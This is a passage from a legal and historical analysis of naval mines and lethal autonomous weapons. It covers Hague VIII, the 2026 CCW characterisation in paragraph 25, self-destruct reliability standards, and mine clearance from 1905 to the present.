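The remaining disagreement is about which of the 1907 rules carry over. The general duties to take precautions and to aim at military objectives clearly do, but the technical requirements are harder to settle. Chatham House extends the one-hour limit to floating mines in peacetime as well as in war. Its experts argued that a mine that breaks loose need not become harmless if it can tell targets apart and the navy has programmed it to attack only lawful ones. The San Remo Manual is stricter and calls for any mine that breaks loose to be neutralised. The experts' argument depends on how well the mine's sensor distinguishes targets. It would be reasonable for a mine that reliably recognised one class of warship, but much less so for a magnetic mine that responds to any large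 steel hull.

### CAPTOR as mine or torpedo

A navy's duties depend on whether CAPTOR is classed as a mine or a torpedo. If it is a mine, the navy that lays it should warn shipping when military needs permit and remove the capsules after the war. If it is a torpedo, the 1907 rules require only that it become harmless when it misses. A navy could therefore avoid the heavier duties by describing a minefield as a group of unlaunched torpedoes.

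The capsule is a mine under the San Remo definition, because it is laid in the water to sink ships or keep them away. The reasoning of 1907 also supports treating it as a mine, because a waiting capsule stays dangerous long after the ship or aircraft that laid it has left. The weapon it releases is an ordinary torpedo, so it makes sense to apply the rules on mines while the capsule waits and the rule on torpedoes after the launch. Read literally, however, Hague VIII covers only the torpedo, because a capsule that listens for its target is not a contact mine.

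Nasu and Letts use CAPTOR to argue that better sensors and propulsion have removed much of the legal significance of the old distinction between mines and torpedoes. They also describe the American Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, which works the other way round. It travels to a chosen place like a torpedo, then waits there as a mine for a surface target. According to Chatham House, it is especially useful for harbours and rivers that a minelayer cannot reach.

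### "Identify, select and engage"

Newer definitions describe what a weapon does and leave out its parts, in an attempt to avoid the problem of 1907. The US Department of Defense set the pattern with a definition, quoted in Conn (2016), under which a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" after activation without further action by an operator. The department kept nearly the same definition when it revised its policy, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines the operator as a person, so whatever it reserves to the operator must be a human judgment.

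The ICRC's description is similar but adds that the strike begins when sensor data match a "target profile", a stored description of the kind of thing to attack. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when the strike will come.

Much of the Expert Group's argument in 2025 was about whether to include the word "identify". The drafters removed it, leaving "select and engage", and later put it back. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a revision of the characterisation that the chair circulated on 3 September, another from the next day, and a note on the weapons' critical functions from the day after that. According to Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the definition was still one of the main points of dispute when the session ended.

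By 18 December the group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), again included the word "identify". It characterised the weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the change to observers on 28 January 2026.

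The word "identify" makes little difference for a drone with a camera, which has to recognise a vehicle before it can attack one, but it matters a great deal for simple weapons. A contact mine reacts to a bent horn in the same way whether a hull, a log or another mine bent it. Under the shorter formula, one could argue that the mine "selects" whatever touches it. That argument is much harder to make if identifying is a separate requirement, because the mine has no information about what it is attacking. The December draft does not define any of the three verbs.

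### Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements

The group met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the draft report at that meeting contained the characterisation. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the paragraph a workable definition that should not be narrowed.

Several delegations wanted a narrower, or at least more exact, definition. The debate of 31 August appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. India had suggested replacing "can" with "designed to", which would have excluded weapons that happen to have an autonomous mode. Czechia wanted to exclude missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, which have only seconds to react. South Korea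 asked for a reference to lethal force. Panama objected that the law of war has no such concept and protects civilians from injury as well as death. Its delegate asked what would happen to a civilian who lost a limb in an attack and survived.

The adopted text settled some of this. Sari, who quotes it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), reports that it covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The attack must be one that results in loss of life, and it must take place without intervention by a human being operating the system. The other main elements of the paragraph are in its subparagraphs:

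- Subparagraph (a) keeps a system within the characterisation even if a person has set the kinds of target or their characteristics in advance. It leaves a system out if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or specific group of targets themselves.
- Subparagraph (b) deals with effects. In the December draft, a weapon stayed within the characterisation even when its user meant only to damage an object or cause injury.
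- Subparagraph (c) keeps the characterisation open to later change. The December draft expressly mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

Before the adoption, in den Bosch read the group's understandings into the record, according to a second machine-made United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of attack, so a system qualifies if it can kill, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. He said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", so its intended purpose and main function are irrelevant. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose or function.

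He also explained the exception in subparagraph (a). A "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke. Its delegate said she would not discuss paragraph 25, but recorded that Türkiye regarded the characterisation as descriptive and open to future understandings.

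The exception exists mainly for "fire-and-forget" missiles, which steer themselves after a crew aims them at one target. Ireland considered the exception a loophole, because the crew's judgment about the target becomes more outdated the longer the weapon travels or waits. The chair responded on 31 August by proposing that personnel must also determine the moment of engagement. He said this would address systems that stay dormant for a long time after someone sets their targets. He did not mention mines, but the description closely fits a naval mine.

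Sari considers the result a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. In his example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair maintained that "operating together" means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may spot the target, a second may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the roles may change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must check whether new weapons are lawful, and Sari points out that they might have to check all the equipment in such a network.

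The capability test also fits awkwardly with the exception, because the test depends on what a weapon can do and the exception depends on how it is used in a particular attack. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even if the crew never uses that mode, but it may not count as one in a particular attack if the crew chooses the target aircraft. Future negotiators will have to decide which of the two governs duties that apply before any attack, such as testing the weapon.

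### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

Some writers assume that mines are autonomous weapons. Dunley does so for early naval mines, and Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among existing autonomous weapons. The ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

American policy is less consistent. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, but it also does not apply to unguided munitions, which plainly do not select targets. The exclusions may have been meant only to prevent arguments, so they don't show that the directive's definition would otherwise cover mines. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says mines may be regarded as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's approach sets them off rather than an operator's decision. The directive's exclusion therefore affects which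 officials must approve a new mine, but it is weak evidence about whether mines are autonomous weapons.

The argument for counting automatic mines as autonomous weapons rests on three premises. The first is the common core of the definitions, that a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets after activation without further human intervention. The second is that no person decides to attack the particular ship that a mine sinks, which is true of every mine except a controlled one. The third is that a mine's triggering counts as selecting a target, because it determines which ship is attacked and when.

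The third premise is the weak one. In ordinary usage, to select is to take one thing and pass over others, and a contact mine does not pass over anything that touches it. Which ship it hits depends on the courses the ships take. An influence mine, however, compares what its sensors register with a setting and ignores whatever does not match. CAPTOR ignored surface ships altogether. The third premise therefore fails, or nearly fails, for the contact mine of 1907 but holds for many later mines. Adding "identify" to the definition divides mines in the same way.

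The argument is more useful when it rests on a problem that mines and autonomous weapons share. A minelayer and a person who launches an autonomous weapon both have to judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful. Many of the rules in Hague VIII address this problem, and so does much of the 2026 text. The comparison is therefore worthwhile even if a contact mine is too simple to meet paragraph 25.

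Several differences limit the comparison between mines and autonomous weapons. A moored mine stays where the navy puts it, so the officer who lays a minefield knows exactly where any attack will take place, and a captain who has the chart can avoid it. When a drone searches for targets over many square kilometres, its operator doesn't know exactly where it will attack, and a captain can't rely on a chart to avoid it. Some mines do move, as the drifting mines off China showed. Mines can also stay dangerous for decades, while a drone's battery or fuel runs out within hours or days.

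Mines also have no learning software. An engineer can take a mine apart and establish what will set it off, as the British team did at Shoeburyness, so the uncertainty in a minefield is mostly about who will sail past. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes that respond to countless features of their surroundings. Engineers cannot list in advance everything that such a system might mistake for a tank. This difference does not affect whether a mine fits the definition, because paragraph 25 covers simple and complex machines alike. Nigeria and Bulgaria praised it for being neutral about technology. But the history of mines offers little guidance on testing software whose errors nobody can foresee.

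Nasu and Letts observe that naval warfare is directed mainly at objects and vessels and only secondarily at individuals. The sea is also thinly populated, although mines still harmed Chinese fishermen in 1905. A warship's status as a lawful target seldom changes as quickly as a soldier's. On land, autonomous weapons have already attacked people directly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine two years ago. According to the drone maker, AI identified the targets. He also reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

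For weapons that target people, landmines are a better comparison than naval mines, and the ICRC has drawn on them. In its working paper, it proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The Ottawa Convention also uses the phrase "presence, proximity or contact" to define an anti-personnel mine.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations), suggest that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. This approach suits mines because it would put a contact mine near the bottom of the scale and CAPTOR well above it, without drawing a sharp line between them. But a treaty ban needs a line somewhere, so negotiators would have to argue over the degree of autonomy at which the ban begins.

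### Hard cases

Two more weapons help show where the definitions differ. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the attack. It searches for radar signals that match those in its memory and dives into the transmitter. The crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar, but not the individual radar. An armed uncrewed boat may be anything from a remotely steered craft full of explosives, like those Ukraine has used against Russian warships, to a vessel that patrols and chooses its own targets.

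| Weapon | Text of Hague VIII | San Remo definition of a mine | US directive | ICRC description | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moored contact mine | Covered | Mine | Excluded by name | Covered, as a rudimentary case | Doubtful, since it identifies nothing |
| Magnetic mine with ship counter | Not covered | Mine | Excluded by name | Covered | Probably covered |
| CAPTOR | Capsule not covered; its torpedo must go harmless after a miss | Mine | Excluded if it counts as a mine | Covered | Covered |
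| Harpy | Not covered | Not a mine | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Armed uncrewed boat | Only if it counts as a torpedo | Unclear | Covered if it can select its own targets | Covered if it selects its own targets | Covered if it can select its own targets, unless the crew picks the particular ship |

These are readings of the wording, and no government has confirmed any of them except the directive's exclusion of mines. The contact mine is the only weapon in the table that Hague VIII covers from laying to explosion, and it also fits paragraph 25 least well. A government that wants to keep mines out of a future instrument would have to concentrate on influence and homing mines, and it could try to use subparagraph (c) to exclude them.

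The exception for specific targets would seldom help such a government. In May 1904 the Russian minelayer off Port Arthur laid its 50 mines across the route of a squadron that its crew had watched, so the crew had a particular formation in mind, as in the chair's example. But the crew chose only the place of the attack, not the moment, and the mines would have sunk any ship that came that way.

The armed uncrewed boat is the hardest weapon to classify, because the answer depends on the legal question. Nasu and Letts consider whether it is a warship, a torpedo or a mine, and each label has different consequences. A warship may pass through foreign territorial waters and may stop and search merchant ships in wartime. But under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship has a commissioned officer in command and a crew on board, so on a plain reading an uncrewed boat does not qualify.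 If the boat is a torpedo, it must sink or otherwise become harmless when it misses or finishes its run. Nasu and Letts think it is likely to count as a torpedo if its makers intend it for a single use, and unlikely to if the navy can recover it. It is also unclear when a boat that can turn round and try again has missed. If the boat is a mine, it has no right of passage, and sending it into another state's territorial sea without consent violates that state's sovereignty.

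Nasu and Letts expect the boat's status to depend on what states call it and whether other states accept the label. Large navies have reason to call their boats warships, since that would give them many more vessels entitled to stop merchant ships. A coastal state that rejects the label might seize the boat, or even destroy it and claim self-defence.

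## Making the weapon harmless when its task is over

However states define a weapon that waits for its target, someone has to clear or disable it when the fighting ends. Mines off China kept sinking ships for months after the Russo-Japanese War ended in 1905. In 1907, the delegates at The Hague responded with technical rules for mines that drift out of the control of the navy that laid them, and with a duty to clear mines after the war.

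### Articles I, V and VI

Article I of the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour, and moored mines that break loose or torpedoes that miss to become harmless immediately.

The one-hour limit lets a retreating warship drop drifting mines in the path of a pursuer. In a current of two knots, those mines travel only about two nautical miles before they become harmless. The hour starts when the layer loses control of the mines, so a crew that stays close enough to sink its own mines could argue that the hour has not begun.

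The wording on moored mines is stricter than the wording on drifting ones. A navy may lay drifting mines that are "so constructed as to become harmless", so it complies by fitting a sound device, even one that occasionally fails. The article prohibits moored mines "which do not become harmless". Read literally, this puts a navy in breach each time a switch sticks, a standard that no manufacturer could meet. The delegates did not address how many failures they would tolerate.

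Article I also does not cover moored mines that stay on their cables. These may remain live throughout the war, subject only to the promise in Article III to do the utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. After the war, Article V obliges each state to do its utmost to remove the mines it laid. Off an enemy's coast, however, it only has to report their positions, and the coastal state clears them. This is sensible, since few governments would want a recent enemy's ships working in their harbours, but it leaves the coastal state with most of the cost and danger.

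Article VI set no date for converting old mines and acknowledged that some states "could not at present carry out the rules". A navy could read this as permission to keep laying its old mines until it had converted them.

### Switches, clocks and batteries

A mine can put itself out of action in three ways. In self-destruction, a built-in device blows the mine up. In self-neutralisation, a device makes it inoperable. In self-deactivation, an essential part such as the battery runs out. A moored contact mine needs a device to destroy or disable it because its horn has no live battery to run down and its main charge can survive for decades in a sound case.

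The usual device is a mooring switch. The cable pulls on a spindle at the bottom of the case, which holds a switch closed in the firing circuit. If the cable snaps, a spring draws the spindle back and the circuit opens, so a ship can break a horn without setting off the charge.

The switch works well when the cable breaks near the mine, because the pull disappears at once. It works less well when the cable breaks near the anchor, because the whole length of cable stays attached to the mine. If that cable is heavy enough to hold the case underwater, it pulls on the spindle about as hard as the anchor did, so the switch may stay closed. The American memorandum of 1906 described mines of this kind drifting unseen off China. The switch is therefore least reliable on the mines that lookouts cannot see. Rust and marine growth can also jam the spindle.

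A drifting mine has no mooring cable that could disarm it by breaking, so it needs a timer. Designers have used clockwork, as well as plugs that dissolve in seawater and let the case flood and sink. Torpedoes were the easiest weapon to regulate, since a valve can flood the torpedo at the end of its run. Navies had their own reason to fit one, because an enemy could recover and study a floating torpedo.

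Influence mines need electric power for their sensors, so they stop working when the battery runs out. But the date this happens is hard to predict, because battery life varies with water temperature and the number of passing ships. Many influence mines therefore also have a timer that drains the battery or detonates the charge on a chosen date.

A mine that blows itself up leaves nothing to sweep, though the explosion may harm a nearby ship. A mine with a drained battery can no longer attack anything, but it looks the same as a live one and its explosive can still kill someone who hauls it up in a net, so a clearance crew has to treat it as dangerous.

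### Mines adrift, 1914–18

Mines broke loose in large numbers during the First World War. Dominion's *Peril from Drifting Mines* (1917), an article in a New Zealand newspaper, gave Dutch and Danish government figures. By 1 March 1915, after seven months of war, 487 mines had washed up on the Dutch coast. A year later the total was 918:

| Origin of the mines on the Dutch coast | Number |
|---|---|
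| British | 484 |
| French | 58 |
| German | 175 |
| Unknown | 201 |

More than 500 mines came ashore on Jutland, in Denmark, in two years. In the Baltic, the Swedish government warned ships that several hundred mines had come adrift near Karlskrona, and later that a whole minefield had broken loose.

The newspaper drew on the British writer H. C. Ferraby, who blamed Germany for the danger and argued that the mines of unknown origin must be German, since Britain and France marked theirs. Even if he was right, the German total would be 376, still well below the British one. The figures show that British moorings failed often, but not which navy built the worse mines, because the counts depended on winds, currents and the positions of the minefields as well as the quality of the cables. *Naval Mines, Decorative and Deadly*, from the Flanders Marine Institute (VLIZ) in Belgium, singles out the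 British Mark 3, which fired when a projecting float turned against a ship's hull. Hundreds washed up on beaches around the North Sea.

A mine on a beach breaches Article I only if it is still live, and the neutral Dutch government avoided saying how many were. Ferraby wrote that diplomats knew very few of the German mines to be dead. He was writing for a British audience in wartime and named no source, so his remark is weak evidence about German mines and no evidence about British ones. The Dutch army clearly did not assume that the mines were safe. In 1917 it asked artillery and engineer officers to dismantle mines on the South Holland islands, and J.J.L. van Zuylen volunteered. Kammelar, Sicking and Wielinga (2007), who reprint his memoir in *De Eerste Wereldoorlog door Nederlandse ogen*, describe the methods as amateurish.

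### The Gulf in 1991 and the Black Sea since 2022

Iraq laid more than a thousand mines off Kuwait in 1990 and 1991. The Pentagon later assessed that more than one in ten of the moored contact mines had broken loose, and that nearly all the acoustic mines of one type did not work. It accused Iraq of breaching the rules of 1907 both by setting mines adrift and by laying moored mines that stayed live after breaking loose. Poor workmanship had made some mines useless against warships and others a danger to everyone. After the ceasefire Iraq handed over charts of its minefields, and ships from several countries cleared them within months. The Pentagon's figures come from a belligerent, but the US Navy had good reason to count accurately because it had to sail through the area.

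Nobody has published a reliable count for the Black Sea. Plotnikov writes that the Estonian cargo ship *Helt* sank at anchor off Odesa in March 2022, allegedly after a drifting mine hit it. That September a mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper near its own shore, and explosions damaged at least three neutral merchant ships in the autumn of 2023. Russia's security service claimed that hundreds of Ukrainian mines had broken their cables. Ukraine claimed that Russia was deliberately setting mines adrift, and its navy's senior lawyer called a mass breakaway of Ukrainian mines "almost impossible".

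Plotnikov does not know what kinds of mines the two sides used or whether the mines had devices to make them harmless. If a loose moored mine damaged the Romanian ship, as reports suggested, that mine did not become harmless when its cable broke. But we cannot estimate the failure rate from one explosion, because mines that did become harmless would drift ashore and attract less attention.

### Haiphong, 1972–73

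The most ambitious attempt to make a minefield end on schedule took place in North Vietnam. Haiphong was the country's main port and received most of its imports, including Soviet supplies. On the evening of 8 May 1972, President Nixon announced on television that the United States was mining the approaches to North Vietnamese ports. As he spoke, on the morning of 9 May in Haiphong, nine aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* were dropping 36 magnetic mines into the channel between the port and the sea.

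Nixon promised foreign ships three daylight periods to leave safely. The navy had set the mines to arm after 72 hours, so ships could pass over them until then without setting them off. About three dozen foreign merchant ships were in port. Some left in time, but most stayed, and no large merchant ship entered or left for about 300 days.

Over the next eight months, American aircraft mined other ports and dropped more than 11,000 Destructors, ordinary aircraft bombs with a magnetic firing device, into coastal waters and rivers. The mines had a second timer to destroy or disable them after a set period. To keep a port closed, the navy therefore had to drop new mines before the old ones expired, which restored some of the human control that a minelayer normally gives up.

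Some mines exploded before their set date. On 4 August 1972 a solar storm disturbed the earth's magnetic field, and dozens of mines south of Haiphong exploded almost at once, with no ship near them.

In the Paris agreement of 27 January 1973, which ended direct American involvement in the war, the United States undertook to remove, permanently deactivate or destroy the mines in North Vietnamese waters. This went further than Article V of Hague VIII, under which North Vietnam would have cleared its own coast using information from the United States. The sweep, Operation End Sweep, began on 6 February. Ships worked in the deeper approaches while helicopters towed magnetic equipment through the shallow channels. The United States suspended the work in mid-April, accusing North Vietnam of violating the ceasefire, then resumed it in mid-June and finished in July. As a final check, a small volunteer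 crew repeatedly sailed a strengthened landing ship through the Haiphong channel.

In all that time the sweepers set off only one mine, on 9 March. This suggests that the timers had worked very well, since most of the mines had passed their expiry dates before the sweep began. It is not proof, because a sweep cannot detect a mine that has gone dead or lies too deep in mud to respond, and North Vietnamese teams had disposed of some mines themselves.

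The conditions for clearance were unusually good. The navy that laid the mines was rich, had recorded where it dropped them and how it set them, and had promised to clear them as part of a peace agreement. Even so, it spent five months, including the suspension, on a clearance that dealt with only one live mine. The amount of work depended little on how many mines were still live, because the navy had to search every channel unless it could be sure that none were, and North Vietnam had even less reason to trust the timers.

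The suspension also exposed a weakness in relying on the minelayer to clear the mines. The United States used the unfinished clearance to pressure North Vietnam, which it could not have done if all the mines had already destroyed themselves and North Vietnam had been able to verify it.

### Clearance after the world wars

The navies of the two world wars left far more mines behind. VLIZ estimates that the belligerents of 1914–18 laid about 235,000. Some 70,000 of these formed the North Sea Mine Barrage, which the American and British navies laid between Orkney and Norway in 1918 to stop German submarines.

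After the First World War, an international committee divided the clearance of European waters among the states concerned. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to sweep the eastern part of the North Sea. The US Navy had laid about 56,000 mines in the North Sea barrage, and in 1919 its sweepers accounted for a little over 20,000 of them. Many of the rest had exploded early, sunk or drifted away, but nobody could establish what had happened to each one.

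About 300,000 mines remained in the sea when the Second World War ended in 1945. Many were influence mines, which a crew cannot clear by cutting cables. The Allies kept some 27,000 German sailors together under British command to sweep German and neighbouring waters, and more than 300 of them died doing this work. Japanese crews swept the waters around Japan, where American aircraft had laid thousands of influence mines.

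Tens of thousands of mines and bombs remain on the bed of the North Sea, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Mine clearance operation ‘Beneficial Cooperation’*. The Dutch and Belgian navies stepped up their joint clearance after three fishermen died in April 2005, and by August 2013 the Dutch had disarmed 1,000 explosives. At that rate, about 120 a year, clearing even 20,000 would take more than 160 years. In 2019 survey ships preparing a wind farm off Vlissingen found five mines, including German acoustic mines dropped from aircraft, according to NL Times' *Naval mines found at off-shore windmill site* (2019). Their batteries must have been flat for decades, but the navy still had to send a ship to clear them before construction could start.

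Article V appears to have had little effect on the scale of mine clearance. Governments cleared shipping lanes because they needed the trade, and stopped where the remaining mines threatened too few ships to justify the cost.

### A numerical standard for landmines

The CCW's *Amended Protocol II* of 1996, which covers landmines but not anti-ship mines at sea, was the first treaty to set numerical standards for how reliably a mine must destroy or disable itself. Its most exact limits apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which an army scatters by aircraft, artillery, rocket or mortar. Troops who scatter mines this way cannot record the position of each one, so they have a problem similar to that of a navy whose mines have come adrift.

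The United States was one of the countries pressing for such a rule. When the U.S. Senate approved the CCW, it recorded the president's intention to seek self-destruct devices on all remotely delivered mines. The United States already had self-destructing scatterable mines, so its own industry could meet the standard it was asking others to adopt.

Under the protocol's technical annex, manufacturers must design these mines so that at least 90% of activated mines self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, normally a battery that runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one in a thousand activated mines may still be able to function after 120 days.

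Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate:

| Time after scattering | Limit | Mines that may still be live |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% | 1,000 |
| 120 days | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, a 99% success rate on mines whose main device has already failed. It can do this only if the two devices do not fail for the same reason. A battery helps because one common fault, a flat battery, stops the mine from firing as well as from destroying itself.

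The limits still leave people in danger. Ten live mines among thousands of dead ones are enough to keep a village off its fields, since nobody can tell them apart by looking. The limits also apply to a mine's design, so an army can comply with them even if its mines exceed them in mud or frost. They do not count mines that never activated, which still contain explosive.

The 10% limit is much easier to check than the limit of one in a thousand. A tester who sees 29 mines in a row destroy themselves can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row, which is feasible for a cheap mine.

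The same arithmetic helps to explain the long sweep at Haiphong. If each of the first 36 mines had a 10% chance of staying live after its timer ran out, the chance that all 36 were dead would have been only about 2%. If each had a one in a thousand chance, it would have been about 96%. Those are good odds for a planner, but a tanker captain might still find the risk too high.

The protocol also improved on Article VI. A state that could not comply immediately was allowed to postpone the limits for mines it had already produced, but for no more than nine years after the protocol entered into force in December 1998. Belarus chose to do this when it joined in 2004, according to the Verdragenbank, and so had until the end of 2007. The protocol is weaker on remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruct or self-neutralisation devices only "to the extent feasible", and it sets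 no limit on their failure rate. It is also weaker on clearance. According to UNODA's summary, *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the government that controls the territory is responsible for clearing it, so the state that laid the mines may again leave the work to others.

### Switching off an autonomous weapon

The 2026 elements contain a much looser rule, under which states should be able to shut down an autonomous weapon where feasible. Under the more detailed December 2025 working draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms.

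The draft's "and/or" lets a state choose between a switch controlled by an operator and a device inside the weapon. The operator can call off an attack if civilians appear or a ceasefire begins, but only while the radio link works. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam that link, so the switch is likely to fail in the conditions for which they bought the weapon. A built-in timer works without a link, but it cannot react to a surrender, and the weapon stays dangerous until the time runs out. Unlike the draft, the landmine protocol requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have both a self-destruct device and a back-up.

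The draft sets no deadline and does not specify the event that triggers the device. Hague VIII does both for loose mines, and the landmine protocol sets a deadline and limits the failure rate. "Timely" could mean seconds for a drone over a town and days for an armed boat on patrol.

The measure appeared in a list of ways to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", next to limits on targets and duration. The numbers are missing partly because its drafters were thinking mainly about stopping an attack, and much less about what remains on the ground or in the water afterwards. A failure rate is less obviously relevant to stopping an attack, although an operator would surely want to know how often the measure works.

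The status of the text also discouraged precision, since a failure rate of one in a thousand would have looked odd in a recommendation that governments may follow as far as they find feasible. On 3 September 2026, the day before the adoption, France and Portugal reminded the Expert Group that it was not negotiating a treaty, according to a United Nations transcript. Den Bosch, the chair, explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Türkiye later listed paragraphs in which it understood "must" to reflect existing law. The list did not include paragraph 36, which contains the measures on control, but the delegate said it was incomplete, according to the United Nations record.

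The variety of the weapons is also an obstacle. The 1996 negotiators were regulating small, similar devices that factories made by the hundred thousand. Paragraph 25 covers missiles, drones, boats and possibly networks of separate machines. In the shifting networks that EJIL: Talk! describes, it is unclear which machine an operator would have to switch off. A maker of armed boats could not test a self-destruct device 3,000 times on complete vessels, though it could test the device separately.

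Old stock now gets less attention than it did in 1907. Under one paragraph of the December draft, states would not make, acquire or stockpile autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could have kept a minimum for training and countermeasures, but would have had to destroy it when it was no longer needed. Den Bosch deleted the paragraph on 3 September because of the dispute over "shall" and "should", and Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

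The December draft also did not include a duty to remove the weapons after a war. Plotnikov imagines a navy anchoring drones off an enemy coast, programmed to attack ships that match the description of a warship. If the war ended, the drones would still be there, and he considers Article V the closest rule on who must remove them. On land, the CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war would cover many unexploded warheads, but it does not extend to the open sea.

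Negotiators could begin with a narrower class of weapon, as they did in 1996. Small loitering munitions would be a reasonable choice, because armies buy them in large numbers and manufacturers can afford to test them. A rule could state how soon a munition must disarm itself after losing its link or finishing its search, and what share may fail to do so. It would also need to cover the warhead after the battery dies, because a crashed drone that can no longer search for targets may still explode when a farmer picks it up.

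## Limiting targets, areas and time

A mine that deactivates on schedule can still sink the wrong ship before then. A navy can reduce that risk only by limiting where it lays the mine, how long the mine stays active and what its sensor responds to. Hague VIII hardly restricted these choices. Article II is the only article that forbids laying otherwise lawful mines in a particular place. It bans them off the enemy's coast and ports, but only if their sole purpose is to intercept commercial shipping.

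### Mining "with the sole object" of stopping trade

Under Article II, which Letts reprints in *Naval mines*, belligerents may not lay contact mines off the enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". Anyone who alleges a breach has to prove that the minelayer wanted to stop trade and that it wanted nothing else, and the second is almost impossible to prove. Nearly every port of any size shelters a patrol boat, repairs the occasional warship or loads stores for an army, and any of these gives the minelayer another object. The best evidence of its intentions is its own orders, which it can keep secret and word as it likes.

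The article also covers only waters off the enemy's coast and ports, so it does not protect trade routes on the high seas. A rule about effects would have been easier to apply. For example, if the delegates had required navies to leave a safe channel for neutral ships, a neutral captain could have seen whether the channel existed.

Germany and France would not accept even this much, and excluded Article II when they ratified the convention, Germany on 27 November 1909 and France on 7 October 1910, according to the Verdragenbank. Their one-line reservations give no reason. A reservation normally works both ways, so their enemies had no obligations to them under Article II either. Because the two countries fought on opposite sides in 1914, the article could have bound only a few pairs of enemies, such as Britain and Austria-Hungary.

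Excluding the rule made sense even though it was easy to evade, because a vague rule still gives enemies and neutrals grounds for complaint. Germany also had a practical reason to keep the option of mining British ports. Its fleet could not hope to blockade them with surface ships, but a few minelayers could slip across the North Sea at night.

### The mining of Japan in 1945

The largest campaign of this kind was the American Operation Starvation. On the night of 27 March 1945, about a hundred B-29 bombers from the island of Tinian dropped mines into the Shimonoseki Strait, the western exit from Japan's Inland Sea. The bombers kept mining straits and harbours until the war ended in August. They flew 1,529 sorties, laid 12,135 mines and lost 15 aircraft.

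American analysts credited the mines with sinking or damaging 670 ships, or one for every 18 mines. The ships totaled more than 1.25 million tons and averaged under 1,900 tons, about the size of a coastal freighter. Traffic through the port of Kobe fell from 320,000 tons in March to 44,000 in July, although air raids and a general shortage of ships also contributed.

Merchant traffic was by far the main target of the Starvation campaign. The planners wanted to cut off imports of food and raw materials and to disrupt shipping in the Inland Sea. Most of Japan's surviving warships were short of fuel and seldom left port. But the planners also wanted to stop the movement of troops and military supplies, and the same freighters that brought grain from Korea and Manchuria could carry soldiers and ammunition. American forces were about to land on Okinawa, and the first missions were meant to make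 it harder for Japanese warships to reach the island through the strait. Because the campaign had these military aims as well, it could pass the "sole object" test.

The question never arose in law. The United States and Japan had both ratified Hague VIII without excluding Article II, but the bombers dropped influence mines, which the convention does not mention. Italy had signed without ratifying and the Soviet Union had never joined, so under the all-participation clause the convention did not bind the other belligerents either.

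Lawyers have since found better wording for a related problem. The San Remo Manual prohibits a blockade whose sole purpose is to starve the civilian population, a rule that on its own would be as easy to evade as Article II. But it also prohibits a blockade if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a government must account for the effect on food supplies whatever it says about its motives. This second test applies to declared blockades, however, and a navy can mine an enemy's ports without declaring one.

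### The San Remo and Newport manuals

A group of lawyers and naval officers completed the San Remo Manual in 1994, under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Italy. They meant to restate the law of naval warfare as it then stood, with some improvements. The manual is not a treaty, but navies draw on it for their own handbooks. Its rules on mines go well beyond those of 1907:

| Subject | San Remo Manual | Hague VIII |
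|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Belligerents may use mines only for legitimate military purposes, including denying sea areas to the enemy. | No mining of enemy coasts and ports solely to intercept trade. |
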